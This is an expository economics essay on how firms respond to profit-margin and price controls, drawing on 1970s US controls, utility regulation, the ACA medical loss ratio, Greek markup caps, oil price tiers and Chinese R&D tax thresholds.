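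From the second quarter of 1972, the commission ordered firms over their limits to cut prices and, where possible, to pay refunds. Refunds work well when a firm knows who its customers are, as a supplier of machine parts does, but poorly for a soap maker, which doesn't. Price cuts can also harm competitors that have broken no rule. Some firms therefore paid the excess to the Treasury, and many cases ended in a negotiated compromise. The commission also refused some price increases to firms nearing their limits, including two large car makers in late 1972.

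Kosters and Ahalt report that by the end of 1972 only a few firms were above their limits, most of them in lumber and construction. The limits can't have been the main restraint on the rest of manufacturing, where the average margin in the last quarter was 7.7 percent, still well below the base.

The commission also rarely refused increases that firms justified by their costs. By mid-August 1972 it had decided 4,741 requests and granted an increase in 93 percent of them. A high approval rate can mean that firms asked only for what the rules clearly allowed. Bosworth thought the rules were flexible enough for most requests to meet them.

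### How firms used their choices

Large companies could avoid much of the cost calculation, though not the margin limit, by signing a term limit pricing agreement. A company that signed promised to hold its average price increase to 2 percent, later 1.8 percent, and could then raise some prices by more and others by less. The commission had fewer requests to process, and the companies could raise prices where they faced the least competition.

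These agreements accounted for about 60 percent of the price increases that the commission approved through June 1972. They especially appealed to companies whose productivity was growing fast. If such a company could make its goods for the same cost as the year before, the ordinary rule allowed it no price increase, while an agreement allowed it nearly 2 percent. Al-Samarrie and colleagues found that many of the companies with agreements were in chemicals and electrical machinery, where productivity growth was above average. The researchers suspected that the agreements helped explain why controls had no significant restraining effect on prices in those industries.

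Firms also responded to how the rules defined costs. The regulations treated interest on short-term debt as an allowable cost but not interest on long-term debt, and Bosworth noted that firms avoided converting short-term debt into long-term debt. He also cited reports that firms were raising list prices while still selling at a discount, so that they would have a high base if the rules changed. For example, a mill that charges $90 for cloth with a list price of $100 can raise the list price to $105 and still charge $90. Under a later freeze on list prices, it could still raise what it charges to $105.

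Bosworth compared the limits to an excess profits tax, with the excess going to customers instead of the government. A firm kept none of the profit above its limit. The lamp maker could have spent its surplus $660,000 on repairs planned for 1973, and its owners would have lost nothing in 1972 and gained in 1973. Bosworth expected firms to bring forward maintenance for this reason, and he thought the cost rules more generally encouraged firms to let their costs rise. He did not measure how many firms acted on these incentives.

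### How Phase III loosened the test

The government began Phase III on January 11, 1973, as a step towards ending controls. It abolished the Price Commission, dropped prior approval in most industries and required quarterly price reports only from firms with sales above $250 million.

It also weakened the margin limit. A firm was now exempt if its cost-justified price increases averaged less than 1.5 percent, which moved the notch up from zero. A firm that was $3 million over its limit could keep the money if it raised prices by 1.4 percent, but risked losing it if it raised them by 1.6 percent.

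Firms could also choose their best two fiscal years from a longer period, which now included the most recently completed year. Suppose the lamp maker's competitor had the same margins of 9, 7 and 4 percent in its base years, but had a margin of 11 percent in 1972 without raising its prices. Its limit would rise from 8 percent to 10 percent, the average of 9 and 11. A good year under the controls could therefore raise a firm's limit for the rest of the program.

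Consumer price inflation rose at almost the same time, from an annual rate of 3.7 percent in Phase II to 8.3 percent in the five months of Phase III. Kosters and Ahalt make a good case that the looser rules, which many people blamed, had little to do with it. Food prices led the increase, although the government had kept its mandatory controls on food processing and retailing. World food supplies had fallen and the dollar had lost value. If companies had been using their new freedom to raise prices faster than costs, their margins would have widened quickly, but the margins of nonfinancial companies hardly widened in the first quarter of 1973 and then fell. The companies' own reports showed few probable violations.

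On June 13, 1973, Nixon nevertheless froze prices again. Phase IV followed in August with a tighter rule on costs. In most manufacturing, firms could raise prices by the amount their costs rose, but could no longer add a markup on the increase. Under Phase II, a firm whose cost for a $10 lamp rose from $9.50 to $9.88 could charge $10.40, for a profit of 52 cents. Under Phase IV it could charge only $10.38, which kept its profit at 50 cents.

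The government then exempted one industry after another from control. Firms could leave the exempt activities out of their margin calculations, so a company with both exempt and controlled products had to decide which costs belonged to which. Kosters and Ahalt describe the resulting comparisons as increasingly arbitrary.

### Did the controls lower prices?

Consumer price inflation fell at first, from an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the months before the freeze to 2.9 percent in the first eleven months after it began. Bosworth admitted that this did not prove the controls were responsible. But two and a half years of rising unemployment had done very little to slow inflation, and he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had slowed by itself just as controls arrived. Wage increases, however, may well have been about to slow anyway, because many unions had recently won large raises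 to catch up with earlier inflation.

Kosters and Ahalt compared prices with labor costs. In earlier booms, prices had usually risen faster than the labor cost of each unit of output. They used this history to predict what companies would charge, given unemployment and the growth of output. Prices rose substantially less than predicted throughout the period of controls. This suggests that the cost rules restrained prices, although any other change in how companies set prices after 1971 would give the same result.

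Al-Samarrie and colleagues found much less when they looked at seventeen manufacturing industries separately. They estimated how each industry's prices had followed wages, materials and demand since 1959, then tested whether those relationships changed under controls. During the first freeze and Phase II, prices were significantly lower than expected only in tobacco and clothing. They were higher than expected in lumber, iron and steel, and other metals. When the researchers ran the same test on profit margins, they found a significant drop only in textiles.

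These results don't rule out a larger effect on the economy as a whole. The method takes wages and material costs as given, so if controls held down the price of steel and car makers passed on the saving, the estimate for cars would show no effect. It also can't separate the effects of controls from those of other events in the same months, such as the housing boom that drove up lumber prices.

In *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, Blinder and Newton (1981) account for the share of the economy under controls, which changed a great deal as the government exempted one industry after another. They estimate that by February 1974 controls had lowered prices other than food and energy by 3 to 4 percent. Prices then caught up rapidly, especially after the program ended in April, and finished between zero and 2 percent below where they would have been without controls. Most of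 the reduction, and possibly all of it, had probably disappeared. The catch-up also made inflation in 1974 higher than it would have been if prices had risen steadily.

It is hard to say how much of the temporary reduction came from the margin limits. Profits made up less than 10 percent of the value of companies' output in 1970, so cutting them can't lower prices much. Kosters and Ahalt calculate that prices charged by nonfinancial companies rose 8.7 percent between early 1971 and the end of 1973, and that wider margins accounted for only 0.8 of a percentage point of that. Even a perfectly enforced freeze on margins would have removed less than a tenth of the increase. The limits may have mattered more than this suggests, because margins might have widened much further in the boom without them.

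### Shortages and waste

The best-documented distortions are price differences for the same material. In the fall of 1973, American copper producers could charge at most 60 cents a pound, while copper scrap cost 77 cents and imported copper over $1.00. A manufacturer with a long-standing American supplier could make pipe far more cheaply than a competitor who had to import. It also had a strong incentive to buy all the copper its supplier would sell, whether or not it needed the metal yet.

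Some products also ran seriously short, including steel reinforcing bars, mining roof bolts and baling wire. Foreign competition had kept profits on these products low, so when steel mills reached full capacity in 1973, they earned more by making other products. Some paper users had to buy a better grade because the cheap one had run out. Cheap clothing disappeared in a similar way during the war, but shortages are common in strong booms, and most industrial countries were booming in 1973. Kosters and Ahalt concluded that controls probably made the shortages worse, but that it was extremely difficult to say by how much.

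There is much less evidence of waste inside firms. Some companies reportedly shipped steel scrap between their own distant plants instead of selling it at the controlled price in one place and buying it at an uncontrolled price in another. Others traded scrap for scarce steel bars. In industries with strong demand, a firm near its limit could gain by granting a generous wage increase, since this lowered its margin and justified a higher price. The Cost of Living Council, which oversaw the program, heard in 1973 of at least one wage adjustment that seemed to have this motive. One reported case shows that the incentive was real, but we can't judge from it how common the practice was.

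Kosters and Ahalt called most of the evidence on distortions "fragmentary and anecdotal". They judged the short-run costs of controls to be "apparently not enormous", because national output grew by about 6 percent in both 1972 and 1973 and most industries showed no pronounced damage. They also warned that output figures miss some real costs, such as the hours managers spent on paperwork or finding scarce parts.

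Defenders of the limits compared them with the alternative of reducing inflation by slowing the economy, which the government had tried between 1969 and 1971. Bosworth estimated that this had put more than two million people out of work and cost over $150 billion in lost output, with little effect on inflation. The defenders considered some misallocated copper a small harm by comparison. Bosworth also argued that workers would not accept limits on wages unless the government was visibly limiting prices and profits too. If so, the margin limit could be useful even though it constrained few firms.

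This argument was stronger in 1972 than in 1974. Controls may have hidden the signs of rising inflation and so encouraged the government and the Federal Reserve to keep stimulating the economy for too long. Kosters and Ahalt considered this possible but thought bad forecasts were the main reason for the mistake. Hardly any professional forecasters had predicted the inflation of 1973.

### The Carter standards

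President Jimmy Carter returned to the idea in October 1978, this time with voluntary standards. Under the main price standard, each company was to keep its average price increase half a percentage point below its own average annual rate in 1976 and 1977. A company that had raised prices by 7 percent a year could raise them by 6.5 percent. This base period was also over before the announcement, but it set lower limits for companies that had shown more restraint. A company that had raised prices by only 3 percent a year had a limit of 2.5 percent.

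Companies that could not meet this standard because of rising costs, or could not calculate it, could use a profit-margin test instead. As in Phase II, a company's margin could not exceed its average for the best two of the last three fiscal years. Total profit also could not grow by more than 6.5 percent plus any growth in the volume of sales. This closed one of the gaps in the Nixon rules, under which a company could earn more profit in dollars at the same margin if its costs and prices rose.

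Which test was easier to meet depended on the company. For example, two companies might each make a product for $95, sell it for $100 and sell the same number every year. Both have a margin limit of 5 percent and a price limit of 6.5 percent, but one company's costs rise by 4 percent and the other's by 10 percent.

| Increase in costs | Highest price under the price test | Highest price under the margin test |
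|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | $106.50 | $104.00 |
| 10 percent | $106.50 | $109.82 |

The company with slowly rising costs prefers the price test, and the company with rapidly rising costs prefers the margin test. The average increase is 6.5 percent if both use the price test and about 6.9 percent if both use the margin test, but about 8.2 percent if each uses the test it prefers.

The Carter standards tried to prevent this by reserving the margin test for companies with a good reason to use it. But that reason depended on cost records held by the company itself. Oil prices rose steeply in 1979 and many companies really did face higher costs, so counting the companies that used the margin test would not show whether they chose it because it was easier. A better check would compare companies in the same industry that bought similar materials. If those with the most to gain from the margin test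 were much more likely to report that they could not meet the price standard, that would suggest they had picked the easier test.

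## When does a limit on profit lead firms to raise their costs?

If a rule caps profit as a share of sales, a firm can sometimes earn more by spending more. Let m be the largest share of sales that the firm may keep as profit. Costs must then make up at least the remaining 1 − m of the price, so the highest price the firm can charge is

permitted price = cost / (1 − m)

Cost padding means incurring or booking avoidable costs because a rule on profit makes them cheap or profitable. A limit on profit margin can make them profitable. If profit is limited to 10 percent of the price, a product that costs $90 can sell for $100, for a profit of $10. If the cost rises to $99, the price can rise to $110 and the profit to $11, so the firm gets back every extra dollar it spends plus about 11 cents. Under the 90 percent excess profits tax, a wasted dollar still cost the owners ten cents.

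A limit on profit leads a firm to raise its costs only if the limit is holding its profit down. A firm that earns 6 percent under a 10 percent limit is allowed to raise its price without adding costs, and if it hasn't done so, the reason is probably its customers or competitors. Most American manufacturers were in that position under the margin limits of the 1970s.

Buyers also have to be willing to pay more. A firm at the limit earns a fixed share of its sales as profit, so padding its costs raises its profit only if the higher price brings in more total revenue. If the limit is 10 percent of sales, a firm that sells 1 million units at $100 earns $10 million. At $110 it earns $11 a unit, so its profit falls if it sells fewer than about 909,000 units, a drop of 9.1 percent. Most firms with a close competitor would lose more sales than that. Padding is therefore a bigger danger where customers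 have few alternatives, as with electricity, or where costs rise for all competitors together, as after an industry-wide wage settlement.

Finally, a limit on profit leads a firm to raise its costs only if the regulator will accept them. An official can refuse to count a corporate jet, but it is much harder to reject a supplier's bill on the grounds that the firm should have negotiated a lower price, because the accounts don't show what price it could have got.

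The arithmetic above treats the extra cost as wasted money. But managers may like having a larger staff, and keeping costs down is hard work. A firm may therefore let its costs rise even when its profit stays the same.

### Limits on the return on capital

Regulators of American electricity, gas and telephone companies traditionally limited the companies' profit to a percentage of the capital they had invested. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, argued that this encourages a company to use too much capital. The company recovers what it spends on wages and fuel but earns no profit on it, while every dollar invested in pipes or power stations raises the profit it may earn.

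Suppose a utility can do a job with either $5 million of labor a year or equipment costing $100 million. If investors require a return of 6 percent, the equipment costs $6 million a year to finance, even ignoring wear and tear, so labor is cheaper. But if the regulator allows a return of 8 percent, the utility can charge customers $8 million a year for the equipment and keep $2 million after financing costs. It earns nothing extra on labor, so its owners prefer the equipment, and customers pay $8 million for a job that could have cost them $5 million. This bias toward equipment disappears if the allowed return equals what investors require. If the allowed return is lower, the utility has a reason to invest too little.

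Early tests of the theory gave conflicting results. Courville (1974) and Spann (1974) found that American power companies used too much capital, but Boyes (1976) found that they didn't. These studies had to estimate what an efficient company would have built, which is difficult when nearly all the companies in the data are regulated.

Some of the rules later changed, which gave researchers better comparisons. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, cite several such studies as evidence of this kind of bias. In one, Fowlie (2010) found that power plants still under traditional regulation were more likely to choose pollution controls that required a large investment. In another, Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008) studied American hospitals after Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, stopped reimbursing most of their operating costs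 but kept reimbursing capital costs. The hospitals shifted from labor to capital. This is good evidence that firms use more of whatever a rule pays for most generously, though it is less clear how much the bias added to customers' bills.

### Why a delay can help

Under the price freezes and margin limits described earlier, firms could exploit the lag between a change in their business and the regulator's response. In utility regulation, such a lag can also make firms more efficient. A commission typically sets a utility's prices from its costs in one test year. Those prices apply until the next review, so the utility keeps whatever it saves in the meantime.

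If reviews take place every four years, a utility that cuts its costs by $2 million a year just after a review keeps $8 million before the commission lowers its prices. If it makes the same cut one year before the next review, it keeps only $2 million. A manager who thinks of a saving in the third year may therefore wait until the review is over.

The incentive reverses for spending in the test year itself. If a utility brings forward $1 million of repairs into that year and the commission mistakes them for a normal annual expense, customers pay the utility an extra $1 million in each of the next four years. The utility collects $4 million for $1 million of repairs that it would have had to make soon anyway. Commissions try to remove unusual items from the test year, but they can remove only the ones they recognize.

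Some regulators have dealt with the timing problem by letting a utility keep each saving for a fixed number of years, no matter when it makes the saving. With a fixed period of four years, the $2 million cut is worth $8 million whichever year the utility makes it, so the utility has no reason to wait.

Delay hurts a utility more when costs rise for reasons outside its control. When fuel prices jumped in the 1970s, many American states let power companies pass the increase on to customers without waiting for a review. This protected the companies from large losses but also weakened their reason to look for cheaper fuel. Cicala (2015), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared power plants in states that ended traditional price regulation with similar plants elsewhere. After deregulation, plants paid about 12 percent less for coal, but the price they paid for gas didn't fall in the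 same way. The gas market was more open, so a regulator could more easily tell whether a plant was paying too much.

### Moving costs onto defense contracts

US law forbids federal contracts that pay the contractor's cost plus a percentage of that cost, because the contractor would earn more by spending more. Contracts that reimburse costs usually add a fee set in dollars instead. But many contractors also sell to commercial customers, who won't pay more just because the contractor's accounts show a higher cost. These contractors gain if they can move shared costs, such as headquarters and factory management, onto their government contracts.

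*Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement* (Rogerson 1992) explained why this can lead to real waste as well as creative bookkeeping. Contractors commonly divided their overhead among products in proportion to the direct labor each product used. Suppose a firm has $100 million of overhead and spends $50 million on direct labor for government work and $50 million for its other work. It charges half of the overhead to the government. If it then adds $1 million of unnecessary labor to its government work, that work accounts for 51/101 of the labor and about $50.5 million of the overhead. The firm has spent $1 million but can bill the government for almost $1.5 million more.

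This can be profitable even if the government doesn't reimburse all of the extra cost. In the example, the firm breaks even when its contract prices rise by about 67 cents for each extra dollar of recorded cost. Rogerson's argument implies that such firms will use too much of their own labor on government products, for instance by making a part they could buy more cheaply.

Earlier research had found that government work was unusually profitable and suggested that contractors were moving commercial costs onto it. McGowan and Vendrzyk (2002) compared the profits that contractors reported on government and commercial business and found no evidence that cost shifting explained the difference. This result counts against cost shifting as a major source of profit, but it is weaker evidence on whether firms used too much labor. It also relies on reported profits, which depend on how each firm divided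 its overhead.

### The medical loss ratio

The best modern evidence on cost padding comes from American health insurance. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act of March 2010 has required insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and at least 85 percent for those sold to large employers. The share spent on medical care is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short must rebate the difference to its customers.

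In calculating their ratios, insurers can count spending on activities that improve the quality of care, such as programs to prevent patients from returning to the hospital, and can subtract taxes and regulatory fees from their premiums. The test applies separately in each state and each part of the market, so an insurer can't use a high ratio in one state to make up for a low one in another. This matters because a single company's ratios can vary widely between states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementing Health Insurance Reform* (2010), a report by the committee's majority staff, shows that WellPoint, one of the largest insurers, had a 2009 ratio of 62.9 percent on individual policies in New Hampshire and 95.2 percent in Maine. Insurers with fewer than 1,000 members are exempt, and other small insurers get some leeway, since a few serious illnesses can change their ratios.

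Averaging reduces the effect of unusual years. An insurer might collect $100 million in premiums in each of three years and pay claims of $76 million, $84 million and $80 million. If rebates were calculated one year at a time, it would owe $4 million for the first year and get nothing back for the extra $4 million in claims in the second. Over the three years together, its claims equal 80 percent of premiums, the required minimum, so it owes nothing. Insurers use a rolling three-year average that mixes actual claims with estimates, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

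An insurer below the threshold gains nothing from saving money on care. If P stands for its premiums and C for its claims, the rebate at the 80 percent threshold is 0.80P − C. After paying it, the insurer has

P − C − (0.80P − C) = 0.20P

On premiums of $100, the insurer keeps $20 whether its claims were $79 or $70. That $20 has to cover administration as well as profit. If the insurer hires staff to negotiate with hospitals, it pays their salaries out of the $20, while its customers get the savings.

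Over a longer period, the insurer can also change its premiums, so the formula from the start of this section applies. At the 80 percent threshold, each extra dollar of claims permits another $1.25 in premiums, which leaves 25 cents more for administration and profit. Cicala and colleagues show that a stricter minimum may therefore not lower premiums. With claims of $80 per customer, raising the minimum from 80 to 85 percent would lower the highest permitted premium from $100 to about $94. But if the insurer bargains less hard and its claims rise to $85, it can charge $100 again.

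### Did insurers' costs rise?

Cicala and colleagues used insurers' reports from 2005 to 2013, stopping there because new insurance exchanges and other large reforms began in 2014. They averaged each insurer's ratio over the five years before the rule to see how far below the threshold it normally was, then compared the insurers that had been below with those that had already complied. In the individual market, the first group had spent an average of 71 percent of premiums on claims and the second 87 percent. If the rule made a difference, the first group's ratios should have changed more sharply from 2011.

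In the individual market, the affected insurers' ratios rose about 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, nearly closing their average gap of about 8 points. Their claims per member rose an average of 7 percent more than past trends and the other insurers' experience would predict. This effect grew from about 5 percent in 2011 to more than 11 percent in 2013. An insurer with claims of $72 on premiums of $100 would reach $80 by raising claims 11 percent, so by 2013 higher claims alone were enough to close a typical gap.

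The increase was also larger for insurers further below the threshold. In the version published in 2019, the main result is that claims rose nearly one for one with that distance. Each percentage point of distance went with a rise in claims of about 0.4 percent in 2011, 0.8 percent in 2012 and 1 percent in 2013. In the group market, where most insurers were closer to their thresholds, claims rose by about 2 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

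The researchers concluded that the rule had not lowered premiums, but their results are slightly more mixed. When they simply compared affected and unaffected insurers, they found that premiums fell by about 2.5 percent, which could easily be chance. When they accounted for how far each insurer was below the threshold, they found a statistically significant fall of about 0.3 percent per point, or around 2.5 percent for an insurer 8 points short. The reduction was largest in 2011 and had shrunk by 2013, when it was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps insurers cut premiums at first because they could do it quickly, and let their claims rise later.

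Officials have a more favorable view of the rule. The federal agency in charge calculated how high premiums would have been if insurers still had their old ratios. With claims of $80 and an old ratio of 72 percent, the premium would have been $111, so a customer who pays $100 appears to have saved $11. But this calculation assumes that claims would also have been $80 without the rule. If they would have been $72, the old premium would also have been $100, and the customer has saved nothing.

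Something other than the rule might have raised claims. The same reform let parents keep children on their policies until the age of 26, required free preventive care and ended lifetime limits on coverage. These changes applied to all insurers but may have affected some more than others. The affected insurers may also have attracted sicker customers, but this seems unlikely to explain a 7 percent rise in claims. Their membership did not grow by a statistically significant amount, and even if it had grown by 20 percent, the new members would have had to cost 42 percent more than the old ones. The researchers also classified all nonprofit insurers as unaffected, whatever their ratios, but leaving nonprofits out hardly changed the results.

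The extra spending may not all have been waste. The insurers may have bargained less with doctors and hospitals, or they may have offered more generous policies, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the data. If an insurer pays $50 of a bill that the patient used to pay, its claims rise by $50, but the care costs no more than before. Marone said in a summary by the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably lowered patients' own payments. Insurers did cut administrative spending by about 13 percent, as we would expect if they put less effort into controlling claims, though the researchers had only one earlier year of data for comparison.

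The study compares insurers with each other, so it also misses any effect that the rule had on all of them. Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found that plans above the minimum moved down towards it, just as plans below moved up. If so, some customers may have got less for their premiums because the minimum became a target. Cicala and colleagues saw very little movement among insurers above the threshold. The difference may be partly due to method, because Callaghan and colleagues looked at year-to-year changes, and an insurer with an unusually high ratio one year will often have a lower one the next anyway. Cicala and colleagues used five-year averages to avoid this problem.

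### Changing the accounts instead

An insurer can also raise its ratio without spending more on care. Around the time Congress passed the reform, WellPoint told investors that it had started counting some administrative expenses as medical ones, including a nurse hotline, disease management and the cost of setting clinical policy. The company expected the change to raise its ratio by 1.7 percentage points. WellPoint expected more than $30 billion in premiums, so the Senate Commerce Committee calculated that the change reclassified over half a billion dollars.

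For an insurer below the threshold, each dollar moved in this way reduces the rebate by a dollar. In the committee's example, an insurer with $100 million in small-group premiums and a ratio of 78 percent could keep $2 million by relabeling 2 percent of its premiums. A stock analyst the committee cites considered a scenario in which companies moved 5 percent.

Some of the items may have been properly counted as medical spending. The law let insurers include quality improvement in that category, and a nurse who helps a diabetic patient stay out of the hospital improves care. When WellPoint made the change, officials had not yet defined what qualified. The company said it would work with officials to meet the new requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Sen. Rockefeller Casts 'A Watchful Eye' On Insurers' Accounting Practices*.

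Relabeling on this scale also wouldn't have been enough by itself to reach the required minimum. WellPoint's ratio for individual policies was 74.9 percent in 2009, so an extra 1.7 points would have closed only a third of the gap. Cicala and colleagues found little sign of larger shifts after the rule took effect. Quality spending was only about 1 percent of premiums, and the permitted adjustments raised the ratios of insurers that owed rebates by 2 percentage points more than those of other insurers. But their detailed data began in 2010, so they could have missed some relabeling that insurers did in advance.

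Insurers could also avoid rebates by overestimating claims. Some of a year's medical bills arrive after an insurer has reported its ratio, so it has to estimate them. If it has premiums of $100 million and expects claims of $78 million, reporting $80 million avoids a $2 million rebate. Deliberately overstating the estimate would be misreporting, but it is hard to distinguish from honest caution.

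Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, examined how insurers later corrected their estimates of claims. Because the rule uses a three-year average, an insurer estimates its 2015 claims in 2016, for example, and updates the figure in 2017 and 2018. If insurers estimate honestly, later corrections should raise the figure about as often as they lower it. The study found that insurers consistently overestimated their claims when a more accurate figure would have triggered a rebate. The pattern was strongest among publicly traded insurers, especially those with a record of poor financial reporting.

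The researchers inferred that about 14 percent of the insurers with a reason to overestimate did so strategically. According to *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits*, a summary by the Fisher College of Business, overestimates reduced rebates in the sample by $219 million over five years, or about 10 percent. It gives the loss across the whole market as roughly $400 million. That looks high, because insurers paid nearly $2.8 billion in rebates for 2011 to 2015, and a tenth of that is $280 million.

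Van Buskirk thought many people would be surprised that the share was only 14 percent. He also pointed out that the method can't show whether any particular insurer acted deliberately. The researchers suggested making insurers pay the missing rebate once corrected figures show they owed it. An insurer would then gain much less from a high first estimate, and regulators already collect the necessary data.

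### Greek markups

Greece limited the markup on fresh fruit and vegetables for decades after the Second World War and abolished the limit in June 2011. A study published by the OECD compared the prices of fresh produce with those of other supermarket products before and after the change. Ending the limit lowered average retail prices by 6 to 9 percent, which implied savings of about €256 million a year.

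Cost padding is one possible reason. If a shop may keep 25 percent of the selling price, it can buy tomatoes for €3 and sell them for €4, or buy them for €3.30 and sell them for €4.40. It earns 10 cents more on the more expensive tomatoes, so it has less reason to bargain with the wholesaler. But the limit may also have given sellers an obvious markup to settle on without competing, which would raise prices even if nobody's costs had changed.

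In 2021 Greece introduced a broader cap, which held gross profit margins on food and fuel to their 2021 levels. The cap ended after June 30, 2025, Millet News reported in *Profit margin cap ends tomorrow for food and fuel in Greece* (2025). Gross margin is the difference between what a shop pays for its goods and what it charges, as a share of sales, so rent and wages don't count as costs. A supermarket couldn't justify a higher price by opening a larger office, but it could if its suppliers charged more. Two weeks after the cap ended, industry sources told To Vima that the market was calm (*Greece Lifts Supermarket Price Cap with Minimal Market Disruption*). This is weak evidence that the cap had made little difference by then, since the sources were retailers and inspectors were still examining their records.

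In March 2026, the Greek government brought back a cap on profit margins for essential goods. The new cap was based on each product's average margin in 2025, according to the law firm Zepos & Yannopoulos in *New consumer protection measures on essential goods* (2026). The old cap had ended halfway through 2025, so a supermarket that then widened its margins received a higher limit in 2026. The new cap expired on June 30, 2026, and iefimerida reported in *Greece Locks In Summer Price Freeze as Emergency Profit Cap Expires* that the government had announced a summer freeze on supermarket shelf prices.

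## How do firms relabel, retime and split activity to stay on one side of a line?

WellPoint's reclassification of its nurse hotline became public because the company told investors about it. Most firms don't announce such changes, so researchers usually look for firms bunching on the favorable side of a threshold. To judge whether the bunching is unusual, they need to know how many firms would have been there without the threshold, which nobody can observe.

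In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, the working version of their study of Pakistani taxpayers, Kleven and Waseem (2012) estimate this number from the rest of the distribution. They sort taxpayers into 100-rupee income bands and exclude the bands around each threshold, where people may have reacted to the tax. They then fit a smooth curve to the remaining bands and extend it across the gap.

Suppose that, under the earlier rule that imposes duties at $100 million of sales, the curve predicts 40 firms in every $1 million band. If 160 firms report sales between $99 million and $100 million, that band has 120 more than predicted. If only 160 firms report sales between $100 million and $107 million, where the curve predicts 280, that range is short by the same number. This suggests that the missing firms are the extra firms just below the threshold.

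Nearly all of the 160 firms that stayed above the line would have gained by moving below it, so they may not have known about the rule or may have been unable to adjust in time. If they had all moved, the pile would have had 280 extra firms instead of 120. Among Pakistani taxpayers just above a notch, 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed and about 90 percent of wage earners did not move below it. Kleven and Waseem infer that without such obstacles the piles would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners.

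The curve can mislead if people have another reason to report a particular number. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, and tax thresholds are also round numbers, so some of each pile would have been there without the threshold. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this using the piles at round numbers that were not thresholds. A 2008 tax reform gave them a good test of the method. It removed the old thresholds for wage earners, and the piles disappeared, except for a small one at 500,000 rupees, where an exemption from filing a return still applied.

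### Why a pile does not show what firms did

A firm that turned away $3 million of orders and a firm that left $3 million of sales off its books end up in the same pile. To tell them apart, researchers need a second measurement that the firm can't easily change. In Pakistan, employers separately reported their workers' wages to the tax authorities. The pile in these reported wages was about two-thirds as large as the pile in taxable income, which also reflects side income and deductions. Kleven and Waseem conclude that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings, although some employers may have helped their workers underreport.

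People can also move well past a threshold instead of bunching next to it. Pakistan taxed people at the higher rates for the self-employed if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Far more people were missing just above this line than had bunched just below it, and many of them had probably shifted more of their income into wages than they needed to.

Even an accurate measurement of the pile doesn't show what people would do under a different rule. *Bunching at the Kink*, a study of prescription drug insurance for older Americans, found that several economic models could reproduce the same pile but predicted very different spending under other insurance contracts.

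### Old oil and new oil

In August 1973, as part of Phase IV, the US government divided the crude oil from each property, usually a single lease, into two classes. Output up to the property's 1972 level was "old" oil and had a ceiling price. Output above that level was "new" oil, which the producer could sell at the market price. In 1974 old oil cost about $5 a barrel and new oil about $10.

Although their 1972 output was fixed, producers could still choose how much to pump from each property. Until early 1976, each barrel of new oil released one barrel of old oil from the price ceiling. On a property that had produced 1,000 barrels a day in 1972, the 1,001st barrel therefore sold for $10 and raised the price of another barrel from $5 to $10, so it brought in $15. On a property whose output had declined to 900 barrels, an extra barrel brought in only $5. Producers had a strong incentive to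 drill on the first property even if the oil under the second was cheaper to extract. They had less room to gain by pumping very little one month and a lot the next, because the regulations required them to make up earlier shortfalls before claiming any new oil.

By splitting a property, a producer could have more of its oil counted as new without raising output. Suppose a lease covers two reservoirs, and since 1972 the first has fallen from 600 barrels a day to 400 while the second has risen from 400 to 600. If the lease is one property, its output is still 1,000 barrels a day and all of it is old oil. If each reservoir is a separate property, 200 of the second reservoir's barrels are new oil. From 1976 the government allowed producers to treat separate reservoirs as separate properties.

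Congress also exempted properties whose wells averaged no more than 10 barrels a day, since their owners might otherwise have abandoned them. This created a large notch. Ten wells that each produced 12 barrels a day earned $600 a day at the old price. Cutting output to 10 barrels a well raised that to $1,000. Some producers got below the line by counting injection wells, which force water underground to push oil out but produce none. Three injection wells would lower the average in this example from 12 barrels to about 9. The Department of Energy rejected this way of counting, the courts eventually agreed with the department, and a large settlement followed in 1986.

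Old and new oil were physically the same and often flowed through the same pipes, so the price of a barrel depended on the seller's certificate, which told the buyer how many barrels were old and how many were new. A trader who bought 10,000 barrels of old oil at $5 and certified them as new could make $50,000. The number of such traders, known as resellers, grew from about a dozen to several hundred while the controls lasted. Some passed the same oil through long chains of sales, so an auditor had to trace every sale to find where the label had changed.

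Refiners who bought the oil had little reason to object. From late 1974, the government's entitlements program made refiners with a lot of cheap old oil pay those with little, to roughly equalize their costs. A refiner that bought oil correctly certified as "old" paid the seller less but paid more into the program.

The largest case was a dispute over classification rather than forgery. Exxon had combined many leases in the Hawkins field in Texas into one unit and disagreed with the government about how much of the oil was old. It lost in court and paid about $2 billion in 1986, including interest. The official totals can't be used to measure how much oil sellers mislabeled in total, because output from old fields declines naturally and the share of old oil would have fallen even if every seller had been honest.

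Kalt (1981), in *The Economics and Politics of Oil Price Regulation*, focused more on how the controls affected production and who gained from them. He found that the controls discouraged American production, that the entitlements program in effect subsidized imports, and that refiners kept much of the money that producers lost. So the line between old and new oil would have had substantial costs even if every certificate had been honest.

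### Research spending in China

China's InnoCom program taxes the profits of qualifying high-tech companies at 15 percent, while the ordinary rate has been 25 percent since 2008. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D). Since 2008 this share has been 6 percent for companies with annual sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales between 50 million and 200 million, and 3 percent for larger ones.

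Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5 percent of sales. If it reports another 1.5 million yuan of research, it reaches 3 percent and saves 3 million a year in tax. It can either spend the extra 1.5 million on research or relabel 1.5 million of its existing spending on office salaries and travel as research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered at R&D spending of 3, 4 and 6 percent of sales, and each size group clustered only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, did not cluster before the reform but clearly clustered at 3 percent afterward. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other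 than the tax cut.

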